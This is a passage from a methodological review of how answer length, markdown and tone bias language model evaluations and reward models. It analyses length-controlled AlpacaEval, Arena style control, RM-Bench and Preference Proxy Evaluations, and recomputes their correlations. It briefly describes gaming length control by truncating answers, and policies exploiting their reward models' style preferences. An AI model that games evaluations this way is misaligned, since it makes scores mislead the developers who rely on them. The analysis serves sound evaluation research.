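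Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length but not formatting. It fits a separate length coefficient φ for each model, whereas Chatbot Arena uses one for all models. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change existing scores, but separate coefficients also make the scores easier to game. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression could then attribute the losses to the short answers' length. Length control raised the win rate of the altered answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

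Length control works quite well against ordinary attempts to game the evaluation. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared its answers with its standard ones. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After length control, these became 41.9% and 51.6%. The controlled win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length instructions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one small Llama model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

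Length control also changed the ranking of policies trained with reward models. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were short, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Three of the leading open models, all trained with PairRM, a reward model that compares two answers at a time, fell eight places each. All three gave longer answers on average than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues say the results fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

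Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The Arena ranking had no style control at the time, so it reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The improvement therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favored length more than people did, although the p-value for the difference between the two correlations was 0.07.

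### What voters and judges reward

Human voters in other arenas also prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on side-by-side votes in the company's own chat application. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of careful thinking, so it also controls for loading time.

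With all the controls on, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth on that leaderboard and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled only for markdown. The API version of o3 did not format its answers consistently, and users had been rating it lower partly for that reason.

Estimates of the effect's size vary. *RSI Arena* (2026) fitted the same kind of regression to votes from two stages of its own experiment and got length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394. The 95% interval for the first, −0.036 to 0.370, includes zero. On Chatbot Arena, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time.

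Voters also respond to tone. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the regression, using a language model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling only for length and markdown does not remove this advantage.

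Language model judges often favour longer answers more than people do, but judges vary widely. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compared each judge's preference for longer answers with that of human annotators. The preference was 11.3 points stronger than the annotators' for GPT-4o mini and 9.9 points stronger for Llama 3.3 70B, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favoured longer answers slightly less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

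That comparison can't fully separate length from content, because a longer answer may say more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated formatting from content by showing judges the same content as markdown and as plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. On a subsample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators and 53% for GPT-4o, the fifth judge. With so few pairs, the human figure has a standard error of up to 9 points, so the gap between 57% and 73% could be due to chance, but the gap between 57% and 97% is much too big for chance to explain.

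Style is probably not the main reason judges and people disagree. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) predicted human preferences from a judge's ratings, with and without terms for stylistic biases. The extra terms could improve the predictions, but most of the improvement came from recalibrating the ratings alone.

### Current practice

Style control has been the default view of the Arena leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. An unexplained "Arena Score" is therefore usually uncontrolled in a 2024 paper but may well be style-controlled in a 2026 paper. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so researchers can check a correlation against both versions. The search leaderboard returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because Arena noticed that style had different effects there.

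Arena now uses the same technique to control for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and it supports style control. Because style control can be turned on or off, two Arena-Hard 2.0 results from the same judge may not be comparable. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives a third kind of score, which adjusts for length but not formatting.

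### How style can produce a correlation

Suppose the people or models that labelled a benchmark favoured long, formatted answers. A reward model that scores such answers higher will match the labels more often, so it gets a higher benchmark score. A policy trained with it learns to write long, formatted answers, and wins more arena comparisons if the judge favours them too. Across several reward models, benchmark score and win rate will rise together, even if the policies are equally accurate and helpful.

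*Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language model judges with concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation between them.

If a study reports the style of each policy's answers, a partial correlation can show how much of the relationship remains once style is held fixed. Let x be the benchmark score, y the win rate and s the average length of the policy's answers. Then

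$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xs}^2)(1 - r_{ys}^2)}}$$

This is the correlation between what is left of x and y after a straight line has predicted each of them from s. If all three pairwise correlations are 0.7, it comes to

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.7^2} = \frac{0.21}{0.51} = 0.41$$

Given those links to style, a correlation of 0.49 between benchmark accuracy and win rate would disappear after controlling for style. Length cannot explain the remaining 0.41, but other shared preferences, such as one for cheerful answers, might.

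Correlating the benchmark with style-controlled win rates is a slightly different test, because it removes style from the win rates but not from the benchmark scores. If the control removed everything in the win rates that correlates with length, the correlation in this example would fall to 0.21/√0.51, or 0.29. The benchmark scores would still partly reflect length, which would no longer help predict the win rates.

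Small studies estimate partial correlations very imprecisely. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.41 runs from −0.41 to 0.87. Controlling for style reduces the effective sample size by one, so the margin on Fisher's scale is 1.96/√(n − 4) rather than 1.96/√(n − 3). The interval is therefore undefined with four reward models. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.41 with 80% power takes about 45 reward models.

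Style can also hide a benchmark's usefulness. A reward model that favors polished answers loses points on Chat Hard, while its policy may gain from that preference in an arena. Suppose such a benchmark has a correlation of only 0.2 with win rate and −0.3 with answer length, while length and win rate have a correlation of 0.7. Controlling for length, the partial correlation between the benchmark and win rate is 0.60, so a developer who looked only at raw win rates would wrongly discard the benchmark. RM-Bench and Frick and colleagues both report style-controlled results, which can help developers avoid this mistake.

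### Is style part of quality?

Good answers are often longer for good reasons. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare number, but it is also more likely to be right and easier to check. A numbered list makes installation steps easier to follow. If voters choose longer answers because they are more complete, γ measures the value of completeness, and style control takes credit away from the models that provide it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could increase length and improve quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applied style control to the French arena Compar:IA, also warns against reading the adjusted rating as pure skill.

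In the example of models A and B, the regression treated the whole 0.24 advantage as undeserved. If half of it reflected better answers, A should get back about 0.10 on average (half of 0.24, in 80% of the battles), which would turn its deficit of 0.08 into a lead of 0.02, practically a tie. The votes alone cannot show what share of the advantage is deserved. The equal-length battles may also involve different kinds of prompts, perhaps ones on which B is strong.

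At least some of what style control removes is not merit, particularly when the judge is a language model. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the content the same. Judges chose markdown over plain prose with identical content up to 97% of the time, so they weren't rewarding completeness. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64% when its answers were more detailed. This result is less clear-cut because the detailed answers may have contained more useful information, although the model itself was no more capable.

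The objection is stronger for human votes, because people may find formatted answers easier to use. If they do, the raw score is the right target for a developer who wants to please them. A developer who wants correct answers should care more about the style-controlled score. Style control probably removes some real merit, while the raw score keeps some bias, so a benchmark that predicts both scores is a safer choice than one that predicts only the raw score. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, which would show how much voters reward style when the content is the same.

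## RM-Bench: four reward models and Arena-Hard

A reward model's preference for long, formatted answers may carry over to the policy, so it helps to measure that preference separately from the model's ability to spot mistakes. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to do this in October 2024 and presented it as an oral at ICLR 2025. They also tested whether its scores predict how well policies perform after PPO. Their abstract says the benchmark "strongly correlates with policy model performance", a claim based on four reward models and the four policies trained with them.

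### Three versions of every answer

Many benchmarks pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes nearly all the answers, both correct and incorrect, except for harmful advice, which comes from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the chat category, Liu and colleagues took 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o answer each one. They then showed GPT-4o 23 examples of inserting a factual error into a text and had it do the same to its own answer. Human annotators dropped the prompt if the original answer was wrong or the error had not been inserted. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

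By default, GPT-4o writes a detailed answer with markdown formatting. For each answer, it then removes the markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarises that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens when concise, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with markdown.

One of the prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

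With three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one, every prompt allows nine comparisons. These are the results for another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on the chat prompts:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| **Correct answer detailed** | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
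| **Correct answer in markdown** | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style (72.1% here). Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the fancier style (93.3%). Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it, where the wrong answer has the fancier style (18.6%). This reward model scored the correct answer higher 84% of the time when both answers were equally short, but almost never when the correct answer was concise and the wrong one was detailed.

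Low hard accuracy was common in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy, 70.1%, of the nearly 40 models Liu and colleagues tested. But its hard accuracy was 46.6% across all four domains, slightly worse than guessing, and 33.9% on chat alone. Some models with lower averages did much better on hard comparisons, including the chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which scored 69.4%.

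### What hard accuracy measures

Hard accuracy depends on both how well a reward model detects errors and which style it prefers. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would get 100% of the hard comparisons right and 0% of the easy ones, without detecting any errors. On chat, SteerLM-70B got 68.9% of the hard comparisons right but only 41.4% of the easy ones, so much of its hard score probably comes from a preference for short answers.

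Arena voters might also get many of the hard comparisons wrong. In two of the three kinds, the correct answer is a 40-token summary and the wrong one averages more than 400 tokens. A voter who misses the one planted error may reasonably prefer the longer answer because it explains more, and a reward model that correctly predicted that vote would get the comparison wrong.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have biases besides length and markdown. Their example is a reward model that strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a bias that RM-Bench doesn't cover. They also suspect that some reward models favour stock phrases such as "think step by step".

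The four reward models in their correlation test come from the Tülu 2.5 series. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained all four from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, each on a different preference dataset. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, StackExchange uses votes on a family of question-and-answer sites, Nectar is synthetic, and Chatbot Arena 2023 consists of early arena votes. Their chat accuracies on RM-Bench are:

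| Training data | Hard | Normal | Easy | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.8% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 8 points |
| StackExchange | 20.2% | 67.2% | 89.1% | 69 points |
| Nectar | 15.9% | 48.1% | 74.5% | 59 points |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 12.6% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 75 points |

The HH-RLHF model leads on hard accuracy because style has little effect on its scores. The StackExchange model is better at finding errors, beating it by more than seven points when the styles match. The Nectar model does no better than guessing on those matched comparisons. In this group, chat hard accuracy mostly measures how much a reward model's scores favor long, formatted answers.

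The sample of prompts is small, and its size is unclear. Liu and colleagues report 183 chat prompts in their text but 129 in their table of dataset statistics. Their chat percentages fit only 183 (3.83%, for instance, is 7 out of 183). Each prompt supplies three hard comparisons, which are unlikely to be independent. Depending on how closely the three agree, the standard error for the bottom two reward models is between about 1.4 and 2.7 points, or up to 3.2 if there were only 129 prompts. Noise could easily explain the 3.3-point gap between them, but not the 33-point gap between the HH-RLHF model and the runner-up.

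RM-Bench also includes DPO models trained on the same four datasets, which offer a rough check. Their chat hard accuracies are 73.8% for HH-RLHF, 38.8% for StackExchange, 22.0% for Chatbot Arena and 15.1% for Nectar. HH-RLHF again comes first by a wide margin and StackExchange second, but Chatbot Arena and Nectar swap places.

### The style-control score on Arena-Hard

Ivison and colleagues had also trained a policy with each reward model, using PPO. Liu and colleagues evaluated the four policies on Arena-Hard with and without style control, and compared the change, which they call a style-control score, with chat hard accuracy.

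They define it as the relative drop in performance under style control, and say that a higher score means less style bias. Those two statements conflict, because a bigger drop would mean more bias. The axis of their chart runs from −0.12 to 0, which suggests that the score is a signed change. If w is a policy's win rate, the natural reading is

$$S = \frac{w_{\text{controlled}} - w_{\text{raw}}}{w_{\text{raw}}}$$

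A score of −0.10 then means that style control removes a tenth of the policy's win rate, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

This score does not measure how well a policy does on Arena-Hard. Suppose policy A wins 20% of its comparisons before style control and 18% after, while policy B wins 10% both times. A's score is −0.10 and B's is 0, so B has the better style-control score, although A wins more often both before and after style control.

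Liu and colleagues found that the score rises with chat hard accuracy. They call the improvement significant but report no correlation coefficient or p-value, and with only four models, even a perfect rank correlation can't reach two-sided significance. Three of the four reward models have hard accuracies within eight points of one another, so the chart mostly compares the HH-RLHF model with the rest. The scores may also be noisy, since the chart's whole range amounts to 1.2 percentage points for a policy with a win rate of 10%. The raw and controlled win rates come from the same judgments, which should cancel some of the noise, but the chart has no error bars.

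The result is still plausible, because a reward model that scores long, formatted answers higher should produce a policy that writes them, and style control should then lower that policy's score more. Given what hard accuracy mostly measures in these four reward models, the chart is reasonable evidence that a policy picks up its reward model's style preference. A developer who wants to avoid a style-dependent policy could treat low chat hard accuracy as a warning sign. The chart gives no reason to expect a less style-dependent policy to win more comparisons, with or without style control.

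### The same test on AlpacaEval

Liu and colleagues ran the same test with AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score is the relative change in length-controlled win rate. They measured reward model accuracy only on the hard plain-text comparisons between a concise correct answer and a detailed wrong one, since AlpacaEval doesn't adjust for markdown. As before, the score rose with accuracy, and they reported no coefficient.

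This time all four policies gained from the adjustment. The chart's axis runs from 0.22 to 0.36, so a policy with a raw win rate of 10% would rise to between 12.2% and 13.6%. On Arena-Hard, style control lowered the same policies' scores or at best left them unchanged. This is probably because the two evaluations compare policies with different baselines. Length control helps a policy whose answers are shorter than the baseline's, and AlpacaEval 2.0's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, probably wrote longer answers than these 13-billion-parameter policies.

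The AlpacaEval score therefore depends heavily on how short the policy's answers are. In the length-control experiments by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo would score +0.83 when told to be concise, far above all four policies, and −0.20 when told to be detailed, far below them. The GPT-4 answers that they cut to a few characters would score +6.

The AlpacaEval test also reuses prompts, because RM-Bench takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard has its own prompts, so it is the more independent test.

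### The policies' win rates

Liu and colleagues do not report the four policies' win rates on either evaluation. The closest published figures are Ivison and colleagues' instruction-following scores for the policies. Each score averages results on AlpacaEval 1, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Training data | Chat hard accuracy | Policy's instruction-following score |
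|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.8% | 47.0 |
| StackExchange | 20.2% | 47.4 |
| Nectar | 15.9% | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 12.6% | 49.7 |
| Before PPO | | 44.2 |

The reward model with the best chat hard accuracy produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the one with the worst produced the highest-scoring (Spearman's rho = −0.95, Pearson's r = −0.59). Four policies are too few to establish a negative relationship. With two of them tied, a ranking this extreme in either direction would occur by chance with probability 2/12, or 0.17. Three of the four scores are also within half a point of each other, and IFEval isn't an arena-style test. Normal accuracy on chat, which compares answers in the same style, predicts the scores little better (r = −0.27).

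Still, these are the only figures that compare chat hard accuracy with something close to a win rate for these policies, and in them higher accuracy tends to go with lower scores. This may be because the Chatbot Arena reward model was trained on arena votes, which partly reflect voters' taste in style, and two of the three tests in the average use a language model judge that favors similar styles. Length control should remove some of that advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0 but not on AlpacaEval 1.

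The four training runs also differed in more than the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe datasets of 60,000 examples each and identical training data and hyperparameters. But Ivison and colleagues report that the Chatbot Arena dataset had 20,465 examples and that each policy trained on prompts from its own dataset. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B* confirms the source of the prompts for the Nectar policy. PPO went through the prompts once, in batches of 64, so the Chatbot Arena policy would have had about 320 updates and the others about 950. Ivison and colleagues say that training needed about 900 to converge. Any difference between two policies could therefore come from the reward model, the prompts or, for the Chatbot Arena policy, the shorter run.

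Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or hyperparameters. All four reward models and all four policies derive from Tülu 2 13B, while the downloadable reward models a developer chooses among vary much more.

### Twelve points from four models

The claim of a strong correlation is also based on a third test. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with the policies' results in maths, code and safety, but not chat, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). The same comparison using RewardBench gave 0.21 (p = 0.51). They conclude that RM-Bench is a step towards a benchmark that correlates better with policy performance.

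Both p-values imply 12 data points. With only four points, an r of 0.55 would give a p-value of 0.45, and an r of 0.21 would give 0.79. The 12 points are the four models, each counted once in each of three domains.

Readers can recompute the 0.55 from published tables. Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, and compared each policy with Tülu 2 13B before PPO. The policy results below come from Ivison and colleagues, whose reasoning category uses the same two tests as Liu and colleagues' maths category.

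| Training data | Maths: hard accuracy | Maths: policy | Code: normal accuracy | Code: policy | Safety: hard accuracy | Safety: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 36.0% | 48.6 | 50.7% | 45.9 | 66.1% | 92.8 |
| StackExchange | 15.9% | 47.8 | 53.7% | 46.4 | 36.8% | 92.6 |
| Nectar | 63.6% | 51.2 | 49.1% | 45.6 | 46.8% | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 13.9% | 49.2 | 50.6% | 46.4 | 19.9% | 79.4 |
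| Before PPO | | 47.8 | | 45.1 | | 91.8 |

We get r = 0.548 and p = 0.07, matching the paper, when we standardise the accuracies within each domain, express each policy's result as a relative change from the last row, and pool the 12 pairs.

Most of the correlation comes from two of the 12 data points: the Chatbot Arena policy's safety result, which fell by 12 points, and the Nectar policy's maths result, which rose by 3.4. Without them, r is 0.20.

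The benchmark's safety results seem to have predicted policy safety for one reward model but not for another. When a harmful answer had the fancier style, the Chatbot Arena reward model scored the refusal higher only 8% of the time, and its policy became less safe. The StackExchange reward model did so only 17% of the time, yet its policy was as safe as the others. The prompts may explain this, since StackExchange questions probably give a policy few chances to learn to help with dangerous requests.

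The maths result is less convincing. The Nectar reward model's accuracy in maths is 63.6% on hard comparisons, 47.8% on normal ones and 32.1% on easy ones. It tends to score plainer solutions higher whether or not they are correct, so its high accuracy on hard comparisons doesn't show that it can judge maths. The policy trained with it may have improved for some other reason, such as the prompts used in training.

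The four reward models' accuracies on code range from 49% to 54%. With 228 prompts and three comparisons for each, the standard error is between 1.9 and 3.3 points, so all four accuracies are compatible with guessing. Liu and colleagues compared these accuracies with results from a best-of-N test, in which the reward models chose among 4, 8 or 16 answers to HumanEval programming problems. They report that higher accuracy led to better choices, but the reward models could well rank differently on another set of prompts. RM-Bench's code prompts also come from a version of HumanEval, and some of its safety prompts come from XSTest, one of the two safety tests for the policies.

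The correlation also depends on which accuracy goes with which domain. Liu and colleagues give a reason for their choice: code answers tend to share one style, so a comparison within a style suits them better. That is sensible, but they don't say whether they settled on it before seeing the results. The same calculation with other choices gives:

| Accuracy from RM-Bench | Pearson's r over the 12 points |
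|---|---|
| Hard for maths and safety, normal for code (as published) | 0.55 |
| Hard for all three | 0.45 |
| Normal for all three | 0.30 |
| Average of easy, normal and hard for all three | 0.28 |

The last row uses the average accuracy that RM-Bench uses to rank reward models. Its correlation of 0.28 is close to RewardBench's 0.21, so most of the apparent advantage over RewardBench comes from choosing a different accuracy for each domain.

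A permutation test that keeps each policy's three results together has only 24 possible arrangements. With the published choice of accuracies, the real arrangement has the highest correlation of the 24, so the one-sided p-value is 0.042, the lowest possible with four models. With average accuracy, four other arrangements have higher correlations, and the p-value is 0.21.

Even without these problems, the correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 would be hard to tell apart. If the 12 points were independent, the 95% intervals would be −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. Both correlations involve the same policies, so testing the difference also requires the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores, which Liu and colleagues don't report. If that correlation were 0.5, the difference would have a p-value of 0.25. If it were 0.8, the p-value would be 0.06 with 12 independent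 points, but 0.60 with four.

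## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models and human votes

The RM-Bench study used a language model to judge its policies. In September 2024, Frick and colleagues had human voters on Chatbot Arena judge nine policies, each trained with a different reward model. They used the votes to test a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They reported that PPE scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the policies' results, and that RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with those results. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

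### Two kinds of benchmark pairs

The first part of PPE has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by 20 leading models in reply to prompts in more than 121 languages. The label is the user's vote. Accuracy is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the winner higher. With this many pairs, the standard error is about half a point, compared with 2.3 points for Chat Hard.

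The second part tests correctness with 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks that a program can mark: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one model, and the reward model has to score correct answers above incorrect ones. This is closer to what a reward model does in training, where all the answers it compares come from the same policy.

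Scores on the human preference pairs are low and close together, partly because individual votes are noisy. The nine reward models score between 56.6% and 66.6%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge with Arena-Hard's instructions, scores 67.7%.

### From 8,000 prompts to 12,190 votes

The experiment had five steps:

1. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH.
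2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness to make the answers more diverse.
3. Each reward model scored all 16 answers. Its favourite became the preferred answer, and an answer from a randomly chosen place in its ranking became the rejected one. The random places were the same for all nine reward models.
4. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's 8,000 pairs, using DPO with β = 0.1.
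5. The nine policies competed on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, against one another and three unaltered Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

The policies all had the same starting point, prompts, candidate answers and training settings. This comparison is much better controlled than the RM-Bench one, in which the prompts and the number of training steps also differed.

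The table shows the results, with each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Policy's Arena Score | 95% interval | Arena Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
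| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| *No further training* | | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |

The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best policy would beat the untrained model in about 55% of decisive votes and would beat the worst policy in about 56%. None of the nine policies matched Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score of 1228.

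Four policies scored below the untrained model, but by at most six points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so these results are consistent with training having had no effect. The top four policies beat the untrained model by 22 to 38 points, too much to attribute to noise in the votes. ArmoRM's policy scored 11 points above the untrained model, which could be a real gain or noise. The votes therefore separate the top four policies from the four that showed no gain, but provide little evidence about the order within each group.

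The intervals cover only the noise in the votes. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, so the experiment can't show how much the scores would change with a different random seed for training.

### How well accuracy predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human pairs was the best predictor of a policy's Arena Score. From their published scores, we calculated a Pearson's r of 0.71 for overall accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.93 (p = 0.03). Spearman's rho is 0.67, just below the 0.70 required for significance with nine models. Ranking the policies by their reward models' accuracy puts 27 of the 35 untied pairs (77%) in the right order.

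The benchmark predicts Arena Score better than reward model size does. The largest reward model, Nemotron with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the correlation between Arena Score and the logarithm of the parameter count is −0.27.

Accuracy predicted policy performance badly for two reward models. OffsetBias had the second-lowest accuracy, but its policy came fourth, 22 points above the untrained model. Skywork-Reward-Llama had the third-highest accuracy, but its policy did no better than the untrained model. A developer would have had to train both policies to learn which was better.

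The nine reward models are also not independent tests, because the Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork families each supplied two. Averaging the results within each family gives an r of 0.73 over six points, but the 95% interval widens to −0.19 to 0.97.

### The two Athene models

Much of the correlation depends on the Athene reward models, which have the two highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Without them, r falls to 0.28 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.85), and accuracy correctly orders only 12 of the remaining 20 untied pairs (60%), not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

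Removing the best two models from a small study is a harsh test. Developers could have downloaded the Athene reward models, and the benchmark correctly picked them out. But the models have unusually close links to the benchmark. Nexusflow developed them, and four of the seven people credited in its *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, the documentation page for the smaller model, also co-wrote the PPE paper: Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu. In *Athene 70B Preview* (2024), its page for a chat model from the same project, Nexusflow thanks LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, for help with testing.

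The reward model's page doesn't describe its training data. If the data included Chatbot Arena votes, the Athene models would have had an advantage on PPE's human pairs, and may even have been trained on some of them. The correlation would then partly show that arena data helps with arena tests, which is less useful to a developer choosing among reward models trained on other data. The policies' Arena Scores would still be sound, since the voters didn't know which policy was which, and a reward model trained on arena votes may well be the best choice for someone who wants to win arena votes.

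The experiment also relies on Chatbot Arena for its data and final votes. The benchmark's human pairs and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts come from the same pool of 50,000 Arena battles. Frick and colleagues say that the MMLU-Pro and MATH training prompts don't appear in PPE, but don't say this about the 7,000 Arena prompts. Malik and colleagues point out that it is hard to compare how well reward model benchmarks predict training results, because the answer depends on which results one chooses. PPE's human pairs had an advantage because they were made from the same kind of vote they were used to predict.

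One accuracy is also in doubt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured many reward models on PPE again. They covered six of the nine reward models in the experiment. For five of these, their results are within 0.3 points of the originals, but they got 60.3% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B instead of 56.6%. (Their company makes this model, so they had an interest in the result, but also had reason to know how to run it properly.)

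With the new figure, r is 0.67 over all nine models and 0.06 without the Athene pair. But if Frick and colleagues ran the model incorrectly, they may have made the same mistake when they used it to label the training data. In that case, 56.6% is the right accuracy for this experiment, but the policy's performance is weak evidence of how good the reward model is when run correctly.

### Metrics that rank models

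PPE also measures how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models that wrote the answers. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues calculated how often it preferred each language model's answers, ranked the 20 accordingly, and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. The agreement between the two rankings did not predict training results. We calculate that its correlation with Arena Score is −0.05 using Spearman's rho as the measure of agreement and 0.06 using Kendall's tau. Comparing the rankings is still a natural way to test a judge for an automatic arena evaluation.

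The two kinds of metric can disagree. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs but ranked the 20 language models most accurately, with a rho of 0.95. Each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so a reward model only slightly better than chance on each pair can still get the ranking right, because most of its errors cancel out.

Errors don't cancel out in the same way in training. Each of the 8,000 DPO pairs comes from a different prompt, and a wrong label trains the policy to prefer the worse answer to that prompt. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it measures preferences on individual prompts. In LMArena's blog post *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, they suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for evaluating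 models.

Another possible reason is that a reward model can rank language models well by recognising the general style of the stronger ones. This does not help in DPO training when all 16 answers come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### A reward model's weakest category

Frick and colleagues also divided the human pairs into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths and pairs of similar answers. They rescaled accuracy in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a category with generally low scores wouldn't dominate. They then summarised each reward model by its score in its best category, its worst, and at points in between. The correlation with Arena Score was highest, at 0.80, when the summary was close to the worst category score.

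The published accuracies give a similar pattern when we rescale them across the nine reward models:

| Summary of the six category accuracies | r with Arena Score | r without the Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.71 | not calculated |
| Second-worst category | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Worst category | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best category | 0.61 | not calculated |

Nemotron illustrates why the weakest category might matter. Its accuracy is about average for the group on maths and instruction following, but 1.1 standard deviations below average on coding. Averaging across categories hides much of this weakness, but Frick and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

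This explanation fits PPO better than DPO, because DPO doesn't let the policy keep searching for answers that the reward model overrates. A simpler explanation is that the training prompts covered many subjects, so a reward model that was bad at one of them would have mislabelled much of the data.

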